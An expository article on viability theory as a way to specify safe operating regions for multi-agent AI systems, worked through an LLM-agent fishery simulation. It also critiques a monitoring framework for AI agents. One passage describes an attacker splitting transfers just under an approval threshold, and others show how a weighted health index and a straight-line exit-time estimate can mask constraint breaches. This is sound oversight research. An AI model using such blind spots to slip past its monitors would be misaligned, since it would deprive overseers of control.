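# Specifying safe operating regions for multi-agent AI systems using viability theory

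## What a viability kernel is

Viability theory is a branch of mathematics about systems that have to stay within limits. A system's viability kernel is the set of starting points from which a controller could keep it within its limits forever, given the rules by which the system changes and the actions available. Ecologists use the kernel to study fisheries and lakes, engineers use it to plan the paths of autonomous racing cars, and *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) applies the definition to the supervision of autonomous AI agents while they run. The kernel might also be used to specify in advance which operating conditions are safe for groups of AI agents that share a resource, such as a budget, a computing cluster or, in the example below, a stock of fish.

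Some states within a system's limits are still unsafe, so listing the limits is not enough to mark out a safe region. The lake described in *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues, 2021) is an example. It takes in phosphorus from the surrounding farms, and its state consists of the rate at which phosphorus flows in and the concentration in the water. The farmers need a minimum inflow to stay in business. Everybody wants the concentration to stay under a ceiling, because too much phosphorus harms the lake's wildlife and annoys residents and tourists. The committee that manages the lake can change the inflow only at a limited speed. The lake also recycles some of its old phosphorus back into the water, at a rate that climbs steeply as the concentration rises.

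Alvarez and colleagues pick out a state in which the lake is within its limits, since the inflow is high enough for the farmers and the water is still clear. But even if the farmers start cutting the inflow at once, as fast as they have agreed to, they can't keep the concentration from going over the ceiling.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty in control engineering and reinforcement learning (training a controller by reward). A controller that only avoids steps that lead directly to failure can still reach, one acceptable step at a time, a state from which every path ends in failure. A safe region therefore has to account for where each state can lead, as the definitions below do.

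### The definitions

Let time run in steps, $t = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ The *state* $x_t$ consists of the variables that, together with the agents' actions, determine what happens next. The *action* $u_t$ comes from a set $U(x_t)$ of actions available in that state; where there are several agents, $u_t$ lists what each of them does. A fixed rule $f$ then produces the next state:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), \qquad u_t \in U(x_t).$$

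A *policy* $\pi$ assigns an action to every state, so that $u_t = \pi(x_t)$. The *constraint set* $K$ contains the states that break no safety requirement at the moment they occur, including the doomed state of the lake.

The *viability kernel* contains the states from which at least one policy keeps the system in $K$ for the whole horizon, which for now is unlimited:

$$\mathrm{Viab}(K) = \{x_0 \in K : \text{for some policy } \pi,\ x_t \in K \text{ for every } t \ge 0\}.$$

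The *invariance kernel* asks for much more. It contains the states from which every permitted behaviour keeps the system in $K$:

$$\mathrm{Inv}(K) = \{x_0 \in K : \text{for all permitted actions } u_0, u_1, \ldots,\ x_t \in K \text{ for every } t \ge 0\}.$$

A set is viable if at least one solution from each starting point in it stays inside, and invariant if every solution does. In *Viability Theorems for Ordinary and Stochastic Differential Equations*, the opening chapter of *Viability Theory*, Aubin (1991) warns readers not to confuse the two, even in simple cases. They coincide when each starting point has only one possible future, as Aubin (1999) points out in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*. They usually differ when agents can choose what to do.

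A *controlled invariant set* is a set $C$ such that for every $x$ in $C$ there is an available action $u$ with $f(x,u)$ also in $C$. The viability kernel is the largest controlled invariant set inside $K$. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues, 2009) equivalently describes it as the union of all such sets inside the constraints. The union of two controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant, since each state can go on using the action that worked for it before. Any controlled invariant set found inside $K$ is certain to lie within the kernel, even if the full kernel is too hard to compute.

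Last comes the *regulation map*, which lists, for each state in the kernel, the actions that keep the system in the kernel:

$$R(x) = \{u \in U(x) : f(x,u) \in \mathrm{Viab}(K)\}.$$

For each state $x$ in the kernel, $R(x)$ lists the actions that keep the system in the kernel at the next step. Aubin et al. (2011), in *Viability and Capturability*, prove that for systems that move in steps, any policy that always chooses from $R(x)$ keeps the system in the kernel forever. They also prove that no larger list has this property, because any action missing from $R(x)$ takes the system out of the kernel in one step. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, represent the same information as a set of safe state–action pairs, and note that restricting a policy to those pairs is necessary and sufficient for safety.

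An agent following the regulation map only needs to check that its next state lies inside the kernel. It doesn't need to look further ahead, because computing the kernel already accounted for later states.

### A fishery with five agents

A fishery from a recent AI experiment is small enough to solve by hand. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, built GovSim-SelfGovern, a simulation in which five agents run by large language models share a stock of fish and can write laws for themselves. Each round the agents catch some of the fish, and what they leave doubles, up to the capacity of the lake. In the version where capacity stays at 100, a stock $S_t$ and a total harvest $H_t$ (which can't exceed the stock) give

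$$S_{t+1} = \min\bigl(100,\ 2(S_t - H_t)\bigr).$$

Each agent needs 7 units a round. In the full game, an agent that catches less can draw on savings, and one that can't cover the shortfall drops out permanently. The derivation below ignores savings for now and requires all five agents to catch their 7 units in every round. The resulting kernel is calculated from Rehm's published rules and is not one of the paper's findings.

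The requirement is on the agents' catch, so it has to be translated into a condition on the stock. Ocaña Anaya and colleagues do this by specifying the acceptable pairs of state and action, then keeping every state that has at least one acceptable action. Five agents at 7 units each need at least 35 fish in the lake to eat today, so the constraint set is every stock from 35 to 100.

To find the kernel one would in principle have to search through all policies. The fishery has a shortcut. Catching less never leaves fewer fish for the next round, so if the agents can't survive by taking exactly 35 every time, nothing else will save them. Under that policy the next stock is $2(S - 35)$ as long as the lake isn't full. Write $D$ for the total demand. The stock holds steady when

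$$S = 2(S - D), \quad \text{that is,} \quad S = 2D = 70.$$

When the stock is 70, the agents take 35 and the remaining 35 doubles back to 70. Above 70, the stock grows until the lake is full. Below 70, the shortfall doubles every round, because $70 - 2(S - 35) = 2(70 - S)$. The viability kernel therefore runs from 70 to 100.

A start at 69, one unit short, goes like this when the agents show the greatest restraint the requirement allows:

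| Round | Stock before harvest | Left after the agents take 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 34 |
| 2 | 68 | 33 |
| 3 | 66 | 31 |
| 4 | 62 | 27 |
| 5 | 54 | 19 |
| 6 | 38 | 3 |
| 7 | 6 | not enough to take 35 |

Every agent eats enough for the first six rounds. In the seventh, the lake holds 6 units, less than one agent needs. An overseer who checked only whether every agent had eaten enough would see nothing wrong until the collapse, although it was unavoidable from the first round.

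*Governing What You Cannot Observe* uses a related quantity, the exit time, which is when a system first leaves its constraint set. If the agents take 35 a round, a start at 69 exits in round seven, a start at 60 in round three and a start at 50 in round two. A start just below 70 can take much longer to fail, and one at 69.9 lasts until round ten. Rehm's game stops after twelve rounds, so a group that began with about 69.98 units would reach the end with everybody fed but leave a fishery that couldn't feed them for another round. The smallest safe whole-number stock is 70 whether the horizon is twelve rounds or unlimited, but the unlimited horizon is better for a safety definition because it doesn't count running the stock down in the final rounds as safe.

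The constraint set is 65 units wide, but the viability kernel covers only 30 of them. In the other 35, the system currently satisfies the constraints but will eventually violate them, whichever controls are applied.

A higher minimum stock would have avoided this. Ocaña Anaya and colleagues study hake and anchovy off Peru under a minimum stock and a minimum catch for each species. They prove a simple formula for the kernel, which applies if neither population shrinks when both stocks are at their minimum and the fleet takes the minimum catch. A minimum stock of 35 in Rehm's fishery fails this condition because a catch of 35 leaves no fish. A minimum of 70 just meets it. If the rules required a stock of at least 70 instead of only enough for today's catch, every state that satisfied the rules could be kept within them, so the constraint set and the kernel would be the same.

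### How much the agents may take

The regulation map for the fishery follows from two conditions. The agents must take at least 35 between them, and they must leave at least 35, since 35 doubles to 70. So at a stock of $S$ in the kernel the total harvest may lie anywhere between 35 and $S - 35$:

$$R(S) = [\,35,\ S - 35\,].$$

The agents still have to divide the catch so that each gets its 7. With a full lake the safe range is 35 to 65. At a stock of 80 it is 35 to 45, and at 70 it is only 35. The width of the range is $S - 70$, the distance from the edge of the kernel. Aubin (1982) observed in *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* that the more controls a state allows, the more flexible and robust its regulation will be. In this example the stock determines the margin for error, so at 72, two units of overfishing by any agent use it up.

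Under the map, unlike a fixed quota, whether a catch is safe depends on the stock it comes from, and this matters for monitoring. Rehm counts a round as an overshoot when the total harvest exceeds half of the lake's capacity, which here means 50. This is the largest catch that lets a full lake refill completely, so it is a sensible measure of whether agents are fishing sustainably, but it doesn't test safety in the sense used here. A harvest of 60 from a full lake counts as an overshoot, but it leaves 40, which grows to 80, well inside the kernel. A harvest of 45 from a stock of 75 doesn't count as an overshoot, even though it leaves 30, which grows to only 60, and the group cannot recover from there.

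The regulation map also doesn't rank the actions it lists. Taking 65 from a full lake is safe, but it brings the stock down to 70, where the only safe harvest is 35, which returns the stock to 70. The agents would have one large catch and then live at subsistence permanently, when they could have taken 50 every round. Anyone who cares about more than survival has to add a second criterion for choosing among the actions the map allows.

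### What the agents actually do

A stock is in the kernel if at least one safe policy exists, even if the agents don't know of it or won't agree to it. Suppose the lake is full, its best state, and each agent takes 14 units, twice what it needs. They take 70 in all, the remaining 30 grows to 60, and the stock is outside the kernel after one round. Rehm's agents also started from a full lake, and without self-made laws they got through the twelve rounds with nobody starving in only 52.5% of runs.

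The invariance kernel is the right object for someone who wants safety without relying on the agents to choose well. If the agents may catch whatever they like, the kernel is empty, since they could take everything at once from any stock. Suppose instead that every agent takes at least its 7 units and at most some cap. With a cap of 8, the group takes at most 40, and the break-even calculation gives $S = 2(S - 40)$, or 80. Any stock of 80 or more is then safe whatever the agents do within the rule. A cap of 9 raises the threshold to 90, and a cap of 10 raises it to 100, a full lake. With a cap of 11, no stock is safe, because if every agent takes the maximum, the stock falls from 100 to 90, 70 and then 30, and in the fourth round the agents can't all eat.

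The viability kernel stays at 70 to 100 under all of these caps. Lowering the cap expands the invariance kernel until the two coincide at a cap of 7, where the agents have no choice left. At a cap of 8, survival depends on how the agents behave when the stock is between 70 and 80. The difference between the kernels measures how much of the safety comes from the agents' restraint and how much the rules already secure, which seems to be the most useful way to read the pair in a system of many agents. A designer commonly controls some of the agents but not all, and this case calls for another kind of kernel, the guaranteed kernel.

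### Where the idea comes from

The mathematics goes back to a 1942 paper by Mitio Nagumo. He considered a system that moves continuously and has no controls, so that each state $x$ has a velocity $f(x)$. If $f$ is continuous and $K$ is a closed set, a solution can stay in $K$ from every starting point in $K$ exactly when the velocity at each point of $K$ is tangent to the set or points into it. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) explains that this condition only has to be checked on the boundary, because from the interior the system can move briefly in any direction without leaving $K$. Aubin's 1991 book reports that mathematicians forgot the theorem and rediscovered it at least fourteen times before 1968.

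"Along the set" needs a careful definition where the boundary has corners, as it nearly always does when several limits define the set. The lake's constraint set, for example, has a corner where the minimum inflow meets the maximum concentration. The contingent cone, which Georges Bouligand and Francesco Severi introduced independently in the early 1930s, provides this definition. A direction $v$ belongs to the cone at $x$ if, for some sequence of steps $h$ shrinking to zero, the distance from $x + hv$ to $K$ shrinks faster than $h$. Nagumo's condition then makes sense for any closed set, including one with corners.

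Viability theory, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed, adds choice. In the 1982 paper, Aubin had in mind economies and societies, whose future nobody can predict and whose laws of motion nobody fully knows. Optimal control theory, the standard approach, assumes a decision maker who can score each possible course of events and who chooses a plan at the start. Aubin proposed a less demanding approach, which keeps only the courses that satisfy the constraints at every moment and works out which controls each state permits, an early form of the regulation map. He thought it was still too soon to apply the theory in the engineering sense.

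Other fields have their own names for the viability kernel. Control engineers call it the maximal controlled invariant set. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) defines the kernel as the largest closed "discrete viability domain" within the constraints, and a viability domain is a controlled invariant set. Computer scientists study safety games, in which one player tries to keep a system out of bad states forever while an opponent tries to force it into one. The winning region is the set of states from which the first player can succeed, and it is the same as the viability kernel when there is no opponent.

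Aubin wrote in a 1982 paper that any control will do as long as the state is inside the region and not on its boundary, and Alvarez and colleagues repeat the point for the lake. This holds for systems that move continuously, because they take time to reach the edge and the control can be changed when they get there, but it doesn't hold for agents that act in rounds. In the fishery, a stock of 90 is well inside the kernel, yet a single harvest of 60 takes it to 60, which is past the edge. Ocaña Anaya and colleagues note that conditions at the frontier, which are most of what matters in continuous time, no longer suffice in discrete time.

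Aubin et al. give a more drastic example. The logistic equation $x' = rx(1-x)$, a standard model of population growth, never leaves the interval from 0 to 1 if it starts there. But in its usual step-by-step counterpart, $x_{n+1} = rx_n(1-x_n)$, the kernel of the same interval is a Cantor set when $r$ is greater than 4, which means it consists of separate points with gaps between any two of them. So the length of a round matters for safety. If agents can act many times before anybody checks the stock, the model has to count everything they can do between checks as one step.

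## Writing down the state, the constraints and the permitted exits

The fishery's kernel of 70 to 100 fish came from a model in which someone had already decided what to track and what to forbid. To define a safe region for a real group of agents, a designer must decide which variables make up the state, which limits define the constraint set, how long those limits must hold, and whether a stopped system counts as safe. Any set of answers yields a kernel, but with poor answers it may be empty, include almost everything, or look reasonable while containing the wrong states.

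### Which variables belong in the state

The first calculation left out the savings that agents in Rehm's full game can use to cover a short catch. We assume here that an agent's catch above 7 goes into its account. The fishery numbers below follow from Rehm's rules under that assumption and are not results from the paper.

The fish stock alone isn't a full state, because it doesn't determine what can happen next. With 69 fish and empty accounts, the group is doomed. But if one agent has one unit saved, 69 fish are enough. That agent catches 6, the others catch 7 each, and the remaining 35 fish double to 70.

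Write $B$ for the group's total savings. To get back to 70 in one round the agents must leave 35 fish, so they can catch only $S - 35$, and their accounts must supply the other $70 - S$. Waiting makes the rescue more expensive, because the shortfall doubles every round. So if there are at least 35 fish and the agents hold equal savings, the group can survive forever exactly when

$$S + B \ge 70.$$

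It also matters who holds the savings. With a stock of 60 and total savings of 10, the stock returns to 70 if each agent has 2 units and catches 5. If one agent has all 10 units, the group fails. That agent can skip its whole catch, but this spares only 7 fish, so 32 remain and grow to 64. The stock is then 6 short of 70, and the agent has only 3 units left. Unless the agents pass a law that moves savings between accounts, the state needs six variables: the stock and the five accounts.

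Leaving out savings made the region too small, which errs on the side of caution, but other omissions are dangerous. In two of Rehm's three games, the lake's capacity shrinks over the first few rounds, from 100 to either 65 or 56. A monitor that tracks only the stock would classify a stock of 80 as safe, even if the lake will soon hold no more than 65, which is too few for five agents. The state should therefore include capacity. It should also include the number of agents still in the game, because four agents need a stock of only 56.

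### Which limits define the constraint set

We can't determine from data which limits to impose, because the choice involves value judgements. *Viability Analysis of Management Frameworks for Fisheries* makes this point about its own constraints. Its minimum harvest, for example, could represent the catch needed to cover the fleet's fixed costs, protect jobs or secure the food supply.

Rehm's two main outcome measures show how much the choice of constraint matters. One requires that nobody starves, and the other only that at least one agent is left at the end. Under the weaker requirement, the kernel of the 100-fish lake starts at a stock of 14, from which a single agent can take 7 forever while the other four starve. A constraint that protects only the fish is weaker still, because from any stock that meets it at the start, agents can keep meeting it by catching nothing. The kernel is then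 the whole constraint set, so the designer learns nothing from computing it.

Limits can also be too strict in combination. Suppose the rules require the agents to catch at least 35 fish a round together and to leave at least 70 in the water. Each number is well below the 100 fish the lake can hold, but meeting both limits takes 105 fish, so the kernel is empty.

To see which combinations work, let $h$ be the minimum total catch and $\ell$ the minimum number of fish left after each round's fishing. With capacity at 100 and no savings, a group that starts from a stock of $S$ can respect both limits forever exactly when

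$$h \le S/2 \quad \text{and} \quad h + \ell \le S.$$

The first condition keeps the stock from shrinking between rounds. The second ensures that there are enough fish in the first round, and because the stock never shrinks, there will be enough in every later round too.

| Stock now | Largest catch the group can guarantee forever | Most fish it can promise to leave while catching 35 |
|---|---|---|
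| 100 | 50 | 65 |
| 80 | 40 | 45 |
| 70 | 35 | 35 |

If the lake starts full, promising to leave up to 50 fish does not reduce the guaranteed catch. Each fish protected beyond 50 reduces it by one.

Gajardo (2021), in *Sobre el conjunto de umbrales sostenibles*, reviews work on collections of this kind, called sets of sustainable thresholds. To compute a kernel, one fixes the limits and looks for the states that can meet them. To compute a set of sustainable thresholds, one fixes today's state and looks for the limits it can meet. If $K_c$ is the constraint set that a list of limits $c$ defines, and $\mathbb{S}(x)$ is the set of sustainable thresholds for the state $x$, then

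$$c \in \mathbb{S}(x) \iff x \in \mathrm{Viab}(K_c).$$

The kernel and the thresholds contain the same information, but Gajardo argues that the thresholds are often more useful. A kernel can include many states that the system cannot reach from its current state, and computing them is wasted effort. The thresholds are also easier to show to the people who have to decide, because a group of agents may have dozens of state variables but only two limits in dispute, which fit on a flat chart. A small set of thresholds is a warning that the current state leaves few options.

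The same trade-off appears in a more realistic fishery, the example in *On the Set of Robust Sustainable Thresholds for Uncertain Control Systems* (Gajardo, Hermosilla and Picarelli, 2021), where the stock adds fewer fish per period once it passes a certain size. If the stock limit $x$ is above that size, the largest catch that the limit allows forever is $f(x) - x$, where $f(x)$ is what a stock of $x$ grows to in one period. A stricter stock limit therefore forces a looser harvest limit. In the best combinations, no limit can rise without another falling. *Viability standards and multi-criteria maximin* (Gajardo and Doyen, 2018) shows how to find these combinations from viability kernels.

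*Viable harvest of monotone bioeconomic models* (2009) offers a quicker check for one class of models. It derives a maximum for each limit, and if any limit exceeds its maximum, the kernel is empty. Keeping every limit within its maximum guarantees that the kernel is not empty when the limits protect the resource, but not when they favour production.

### How long the limits must hold

Gajardo's definition of the kernel allows either a fixed number of rounds or no end date. The choice matters most when a system can't meet its constraints forever. Once the lake's capacity has fallen to 65, the most the agents can take without reducing the stock is 32.5 fish a round. Five agents need 35, so any savings eventually run out, and the kernel with no end date is empty.

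The agents can still survive all twelve rounds of Rehm's game. The lake's capacity falls from 100 to 85, 70 and then 65. In the first three rounds, the agents should leave just enough fish to fill the next round's smaller lake and catch the rest. They therefore catch 57.5, 50 and 37.5, which adds 40 units to their savings. From then on, they catch 32.5 a round and draw 2.5 from savings. After round twelve, they still have 17.5 units, and the lake refills to its capacity of 65.

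Rehm says this game has no slack. That is true if the agents take half of the lake's capacity each round, because the catches then add up to exactly what five agents need. The extra 17.5 units come from catching fish that the shrinking lake couldn't have held.

| Capacity settles at | Rounds in which all five eat, without savings | With savings and the best possible play |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | no limit | no limit |
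| 65 | 6 | 22 |
| 56 | 5 | 11 |

The last row matches Rehm's statement that the harshest game is infeasible through harvest alone. Even with perfect planning, the agents fall one round short.

A finite-horizon kernel always contains the infinite-horizon kernel, because a policy that keeps the system within its constraints forever also does so for twelve rounds. It is therefore an outer approximation, and can include states from which no policy keeps the system within its constraints forever. This error can shrink as the horizon grows. Gajardo and colleagues computed sustainable thresholds for 10, 25 and 50 periods and found that the results approached the infinite-horizon set, which they knew from a formula.

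When the endless kernel is empty, lengthening the horizon eventually makes the region disappear. A designer can instead keep the finite horizon and add a condition on the final state, which Gajardo and colleagues' definition permits. For the lake of 65, the condition might require the agents to finish round twelve with 17.5 units saved and to leave enough fish to fill the lake. This rules out plans that feed everybody until the last round and leave nothing behind. It also gives the agents ten more rounds to find another source of food or reduce their demand.

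### Whether stopping counts as safe

One way to reduce demand is to remove an agent. Under Rehm's stricter measure, a run succeeds if the group reaches round twelve and nobody has starved, and an agent that the others voted out doesn't count as starved. Exile is therefore a permitted exit, and it changes the kernel. With a capacity of 65, no stock can support five agents forever, but any stock from 56 to 65 can support four. With a capacity of 56, four agents can survive only if the lake is full every round. Such a region is acceptable only if exile is, so the designer has to settle that before computing anything. Rehm also tried giving the group a treasury at the start, which avoids the need to remove anyone.

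Stopping the whole system is the broadest exit. Suppose the fishing agents can halt at any time and a halted fishery counts as safe. Then every stock level is in the kernel, even a stock of one fish. But agents that halt with empty accounts starve in the same round, so the kernel is this large only because the definition of safe leaves out what halting does to the agents.

A halt can instead be an ordinary action with a cost. Skipping one round's fishing uses 35 units of savings. With 35 fish in the lake, a group with 7 units in each account can afford to skip a round, which doubles the stock to 70, but a group with no savings can't.

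Viability theory has a stricter way to handle exits, the *capture basin*. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (Kittel, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the set of states from which some policy can reach a chosen target in finite time without leaving the constraint set on the way. For AI agents, the target could be the states in which it is acceptable to switch them off, when no payment is half made and nobody is waiting on their next action. Stopping would then count as safe only from states in the capture basin.

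Kittel and colleagues also distinguish states that need continuing management from "shelters", where the system stays within its limits when left alone. Nobody is managing a halted system, so the target should lie inside a shelter. In some states, a system can stay within its limits under constant management but can reach a shelter only by breaking a limit on the way. A designer whose system might get into such a state has to say whether it may temporarily break a limit to reach a shelter.

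### The Agent Viability Framework

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, April 2026) applies viability theory to AI agents. Its Agent Viability Framework monitors an agent, such as one that approves loans or moves money, and tightens the controls on it when its behaviour drifts. The state has seven components. Two describe the agent's recent transaction outcomes and tool calls, and two measure how far each has drifted from a reference pattern. The other three are the gap between groups of people in how often the system blocks them, a stability score for the part of the system that learns the thresholds, and the current thresholds.

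Three constraints limit drift ("safety"), unequal treatment ("fairness") and instability. Each has a margin, which is the unused fraction of the limit:

$$d = \frac{\text{limit} - \text{current value}}{\text{limit}}.$$

The margin is 1 when there is no drift, gap or instability, 0 at the limit and negative beyond it. For safety, the framework uses the smaller of the margins for transactions and tool calls. In the paper's example, the fairness limit is a difference of 0.25 in block rates.

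These seven components are not quite a state by the definition in the previous section. The drift measures summarise the last 200 or 300 operations, so their next values also depend on which old operation drops out of the window, and the components don't include that information. The paper also gives no rule for how the state changes in response to the controls. Its "viability space" is a constraint set, the set of states in which all three margins are positive. Without a rule of change, nobody can work out which of those states lead out of the set no matter which controls are used.

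One of the paper's worked examples shows how a missing state variable can hide an attack. An attacker tries to send five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, each just under the $5,000 threshold for a second approval. The framework's health score starts at 0.913 and barely changes. A separate component that examines sequences of actions blocks the fifth transfer. Including a running total for each destination would have made the danger visible in the state.

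When agents share a resource, the state needs to include that resource. Marín and Chaudhary leave multi-agent systems to future work, but suggest intersecting the agents' individual regions and adding terms for their interactions. The intersection alone wouldn't protect the fishery, because five agents that each kept to a limit of 14 fish could still push a full lake out of the kernel in one round.

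#### The viability index and the exit-time estimate

The health score, called the viability index, is a weighted average of the three margins after the framework has cut each one off at −1 and 1:

$$VI = 0.5\,d_{\text{safety}} + 0.3\,d_{\text{fairness}} + 0.2\,d_{\text{stability}}.$$

An average can hide a broken constraint. If the safety margin is −0.1 and the other two are 1, the index is $-0.05 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.45$, which looks healthy even though the system has already left its constraint set. The framework's automatic controller, the Autopilot, responds when the index falls below 0.3. If the other two margins are 1, even the most severe fairness violation, a margin of −1, leaves the index at 0.4.

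The paper's figures show the same effect. In its example of a loan-approval agent, the gap in block rates between a minority group and everyone else grows steadily. If nobody intervenes, the fairness margin is −0.04 after 500 operations, but the index is still 0.634.

The framework also estimates how long the system has before it leaves the safe region, by fitting a straight line to the last 50 values of the index and extending it to zero. The index can't reach zero until at least one constraint is broken, so this is an estimate of an upper bound on the true exit time. After 300 operations, the loan example has an estimated 1,219 operations left, but the fairness limit would be broken in about 181. The paper calls the estimate "conservative", even though it errs toward warning too late.

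Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge both problems and reply that the framework also checks each constraint separately. It classifies the system as interior, boundary or exterior by its smallest margin, so a negative margin on any constraint puts the system in the exterior, whatever the value of the index. This answers the objection to the index, because the smallest margin is positive exactly when all the constraints hold.

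It helps less with timing. The Autopilot's three viability triggers are a low index, a short estimated exit time, and a system that is already in the exterior. Entering the boundary region is not a trigger. In the loan example, the Autopilot steps in early, at operation 300, only because the operator had set a separate target for the gap in block rates. The paper suggests fitting a line to each margin instead of to the index. With the paper's numbers, this would have predicted the fairness violation almost exactly.

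#### What the STOP theorem proves

The Autopilot controls four thresholds, which together form its action $u$. It may tighten them, leave them alone or shut the agent down, but it may never loosen them. The paper presents this as a regulation map:

$$R_A(\theta) = \{u' \le u_{\text{current}}\} \cup \{\text{STOP}\},$$

where $\theta$ is the behavioural state. A regulation map in the sense of the previous section contains only actions that keep the system in the kernel. $R_A$ contains everything the Autopilot is allowed to do, including leaving the thresholds alone when the agent is about to break a limit.

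Theorem 3.1 states that the kernel under this map is not empty. This result depends on enlarging the viability space to include every state in which STOP has been used. The proof uses a simple policy that changes nothing until the system reaches the boundary, then chooses STOP. The stopped system is inside the enlarged space by definition, so it never leaves.

The argument uses no facts about the agent, the constraints or the speed of drift. It would work equally well for a fishery one round from collapse, if a halted fishery counted as safe. It also assumes that the Autopilot can act at the boundary, but an agent that acts in discrete steps can jump over the boundary. The theorem does establish that the Autopilot always has a permitted action. The paper calls the theorem "deliberately weak" and says that it doesn't show the system can stay within its limits without STOP. The paper doesn't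 model what happens after a shutdown, when people take over. The same difficulty arises for safety shields that can halt every agent at once.

The paper has no measured results. Its examples work through the equations with assumed parameters, and it leaves empirical evaluation, including detection rates and false alarms, to later work. According to the paper, a stronger theorem would require that tightening the thresholds counteract drift faster than drift pushes the agent towards its limits. Nobody can check that condition without first stating how fast the drift could be.

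## Deciding what the region must withstand: other agents, model error and noise

The fishery's kernel of 70 to 100 fish depends on three assumptions: one policy directs all five agents, the fish they leave exactly double, and chance plays no part. A designer can rarely count on all three, because some of the agents may belong to other people, the growth rate is an estimate, and some years are bad. Dropping any of these assumptions changes what it means for "some policy" to keep the system safe, and usually shrinks the region.

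### Which agents the designer controls

Let $u$ stand for the actions of the controlled agents and $v$ for everything the designer doesn't control, which includes the other agents' actions and any disturbances. The designer states bounds $V(x)$ on what $v$ can be, and the next state is $f(x,u,v)$. A policy $\pi$ now chooses only $u$. Three kernels follow, depending on who has to cooperate:

$$\mathrm{Joint}(K) = \{x_0 : \exists \pi\ \ \exists v_0, v_1, \ldots\ \text{ such that } x_t \in K \text{ for all } t\}$$

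$$\mathrm{Guar}(K) = \{x_0 : \exists \pi\ \ \forall v_0, v_1, \ldots\,,\ \ x_t \in K \text{ for all } t\}$$

$$\mathrm{Inv}(K) = \{x_0 : \forall u_0, u_1, \ldots\ \ \forall v_0, v_1, \ldots\,,\ \ x_t \in K \text{ for all } t\}$$

The *joint kernel* is the viability kernel from the first section, with every agent working towards the same end. *Differential Games*, the fourteenth chapter of Aubin's *Viability Theory*, calls the corresponding property playability. The *guaranteed kernel* requires the controlled agents to succeed whatever the others do within their bounds. The invariance kernel is the same as in the first section. The joint kernel contains the guaranteed kernel, which contains the invariance kernel.

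In the fishery, suppose that $m$ of the five agents are uncontrolled and that each of them may take anything from 7 to $q$ units a round. (The fishery figures in this section follow from Rehm's rules and are not in the paper.) The controlled agents can do no better than take 7 each. In the worst case the group therefore takes $7(5-m) + qm$, and the break-even stock is twice that:

$$S = 2\bigl(7(5-m) + qm\bigr).$$

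| Uncontrolled agents | Smallest safe stock if each may take up to 10 | Highest cap that leaves any stock safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | no cap needed |
| 1 | 76 | 22 |
| 2 | 82 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 88 | 12 |
| 4 | 94 | 10.75 |
| 5 | 100 | 10 |

The last column comes from a fixed amount of slack. A full lake can supply 50 fish every round and the agents need 35, so the uncontrolled agents together can take at most 15 more than they need. Splitting such an allowance into quotas is a separate problem.

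If one agent is allowed to take more than 22 units, it can use up all the slack by itself, so the region is empty. If it takes 23 every round while the other four take their minimum, a full lake falls to 98, 94, 86, 70 and then 38, and in the sixth round the other four can't all take their minimum. The region is empty even if this agent has never taken more than 8, because the guaranteed kernel depends on what the bounds allow, not on what is likely. An enforced cap, such as a rate limit on a shared computing service, can therefore enlarge the region more than a record of good behaviour can.

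Treating cooperative agents as opponents is safe, since it gives a set inside the true kernel, but that set can exclude states that are viable when the agents cooperate. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) applies the same idea to the parts of a large system. It treats the variables of one part as a worst-case disturbance to another, which gives a smaller problem with a conservative answer.

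An invariance result also exists for a more realistic fishery. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, study $N$ learning agents who each choose a fishing effort between 0 and $\mathcal{E}_{\max}$. The catch is proportional to the total effort and also to the stock, so fish become harder to catch as they become scarce. The unfished stock settles at a level $S_{eq}$, and a small stock grows by a factor of about $e^r$ per step. The paper proves that agents who all fish at full effort never deplete the stock if

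$$S_{eq} > \frac{e^r N \mathcal{E}_{\max}}{2(e^r - 1)}.$$

Danassis and colleagues call the right-hand side the *limit of sustainable harvesting*. With $r = 1$ and a maximum effort of 1, this limit is about 0.79 units of natural stock per agent. At this level, the agents take 63% of the fish in each step. When the stock is low, the remaining 37% grows by a factor of $e$, which is just enough to restore the stock. Below 0.5 units per agent, the agents can empty the fishery in one step.

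The theorem protects the stock but not the agents' income, which is poor near the limit because the stock stays low. The limit still mattered in the experiments, because groups of 32 or 64 agents with no shared signal to coordinate by learned to avoid depletion only in fisheries where depletion was impossible.

### Who moves first and who sees what

The guaranteed kernel requires the controlled agents to commit themselves before they know what the others will do. If they can see the others' moves first, they may be able to hold a larger region. The difference lies in the order of two quantifiers. For a set $C$ inside the constraint set, the two conditions are

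$$\text{commit first:}\quad \forall x \in C\ \ \exists u\ \ \forall v,\ \ f(x,u,v) \in C$$

$$\text{see, then respond:}\quad \forall x \in C\ \ \forall v\ \ \exists u,\ \ f(x,u,v) \in C$$

The largest set that meets the first condition is the *leadership kernel*, which is the guaranteed kernel when agents act in rounds. The largest set that meets the second is the *discriminating kernel*. Both names come from differential games, in which two players steer one system with opposite aims. In *Some algorithms for differential games with two players and one target*, Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1994) name the players Ursula, who wants the system to reach a forbidden target, and Victor, who wants to avoid it forever. For games played in rounds, they prove that if Victor sees Ursula's move before choosing his own, the discriminating kernel is exactly the set of states from which he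 can win. From every other state, Ursula can force the system into the target in a finite number of rounds.

In the fishery so far, the order makes no difference to the kernel, because taking 7 each is the safest choice for the controlled agents whatever the others do. Seeing the others' catch only helps them judge whether they can safely take more. With a full lake and one uncontrolled agent capped at 10, the four controlled agents can safely take 52 between them without knowing its catch. If they know it took only 7, they can take 55.

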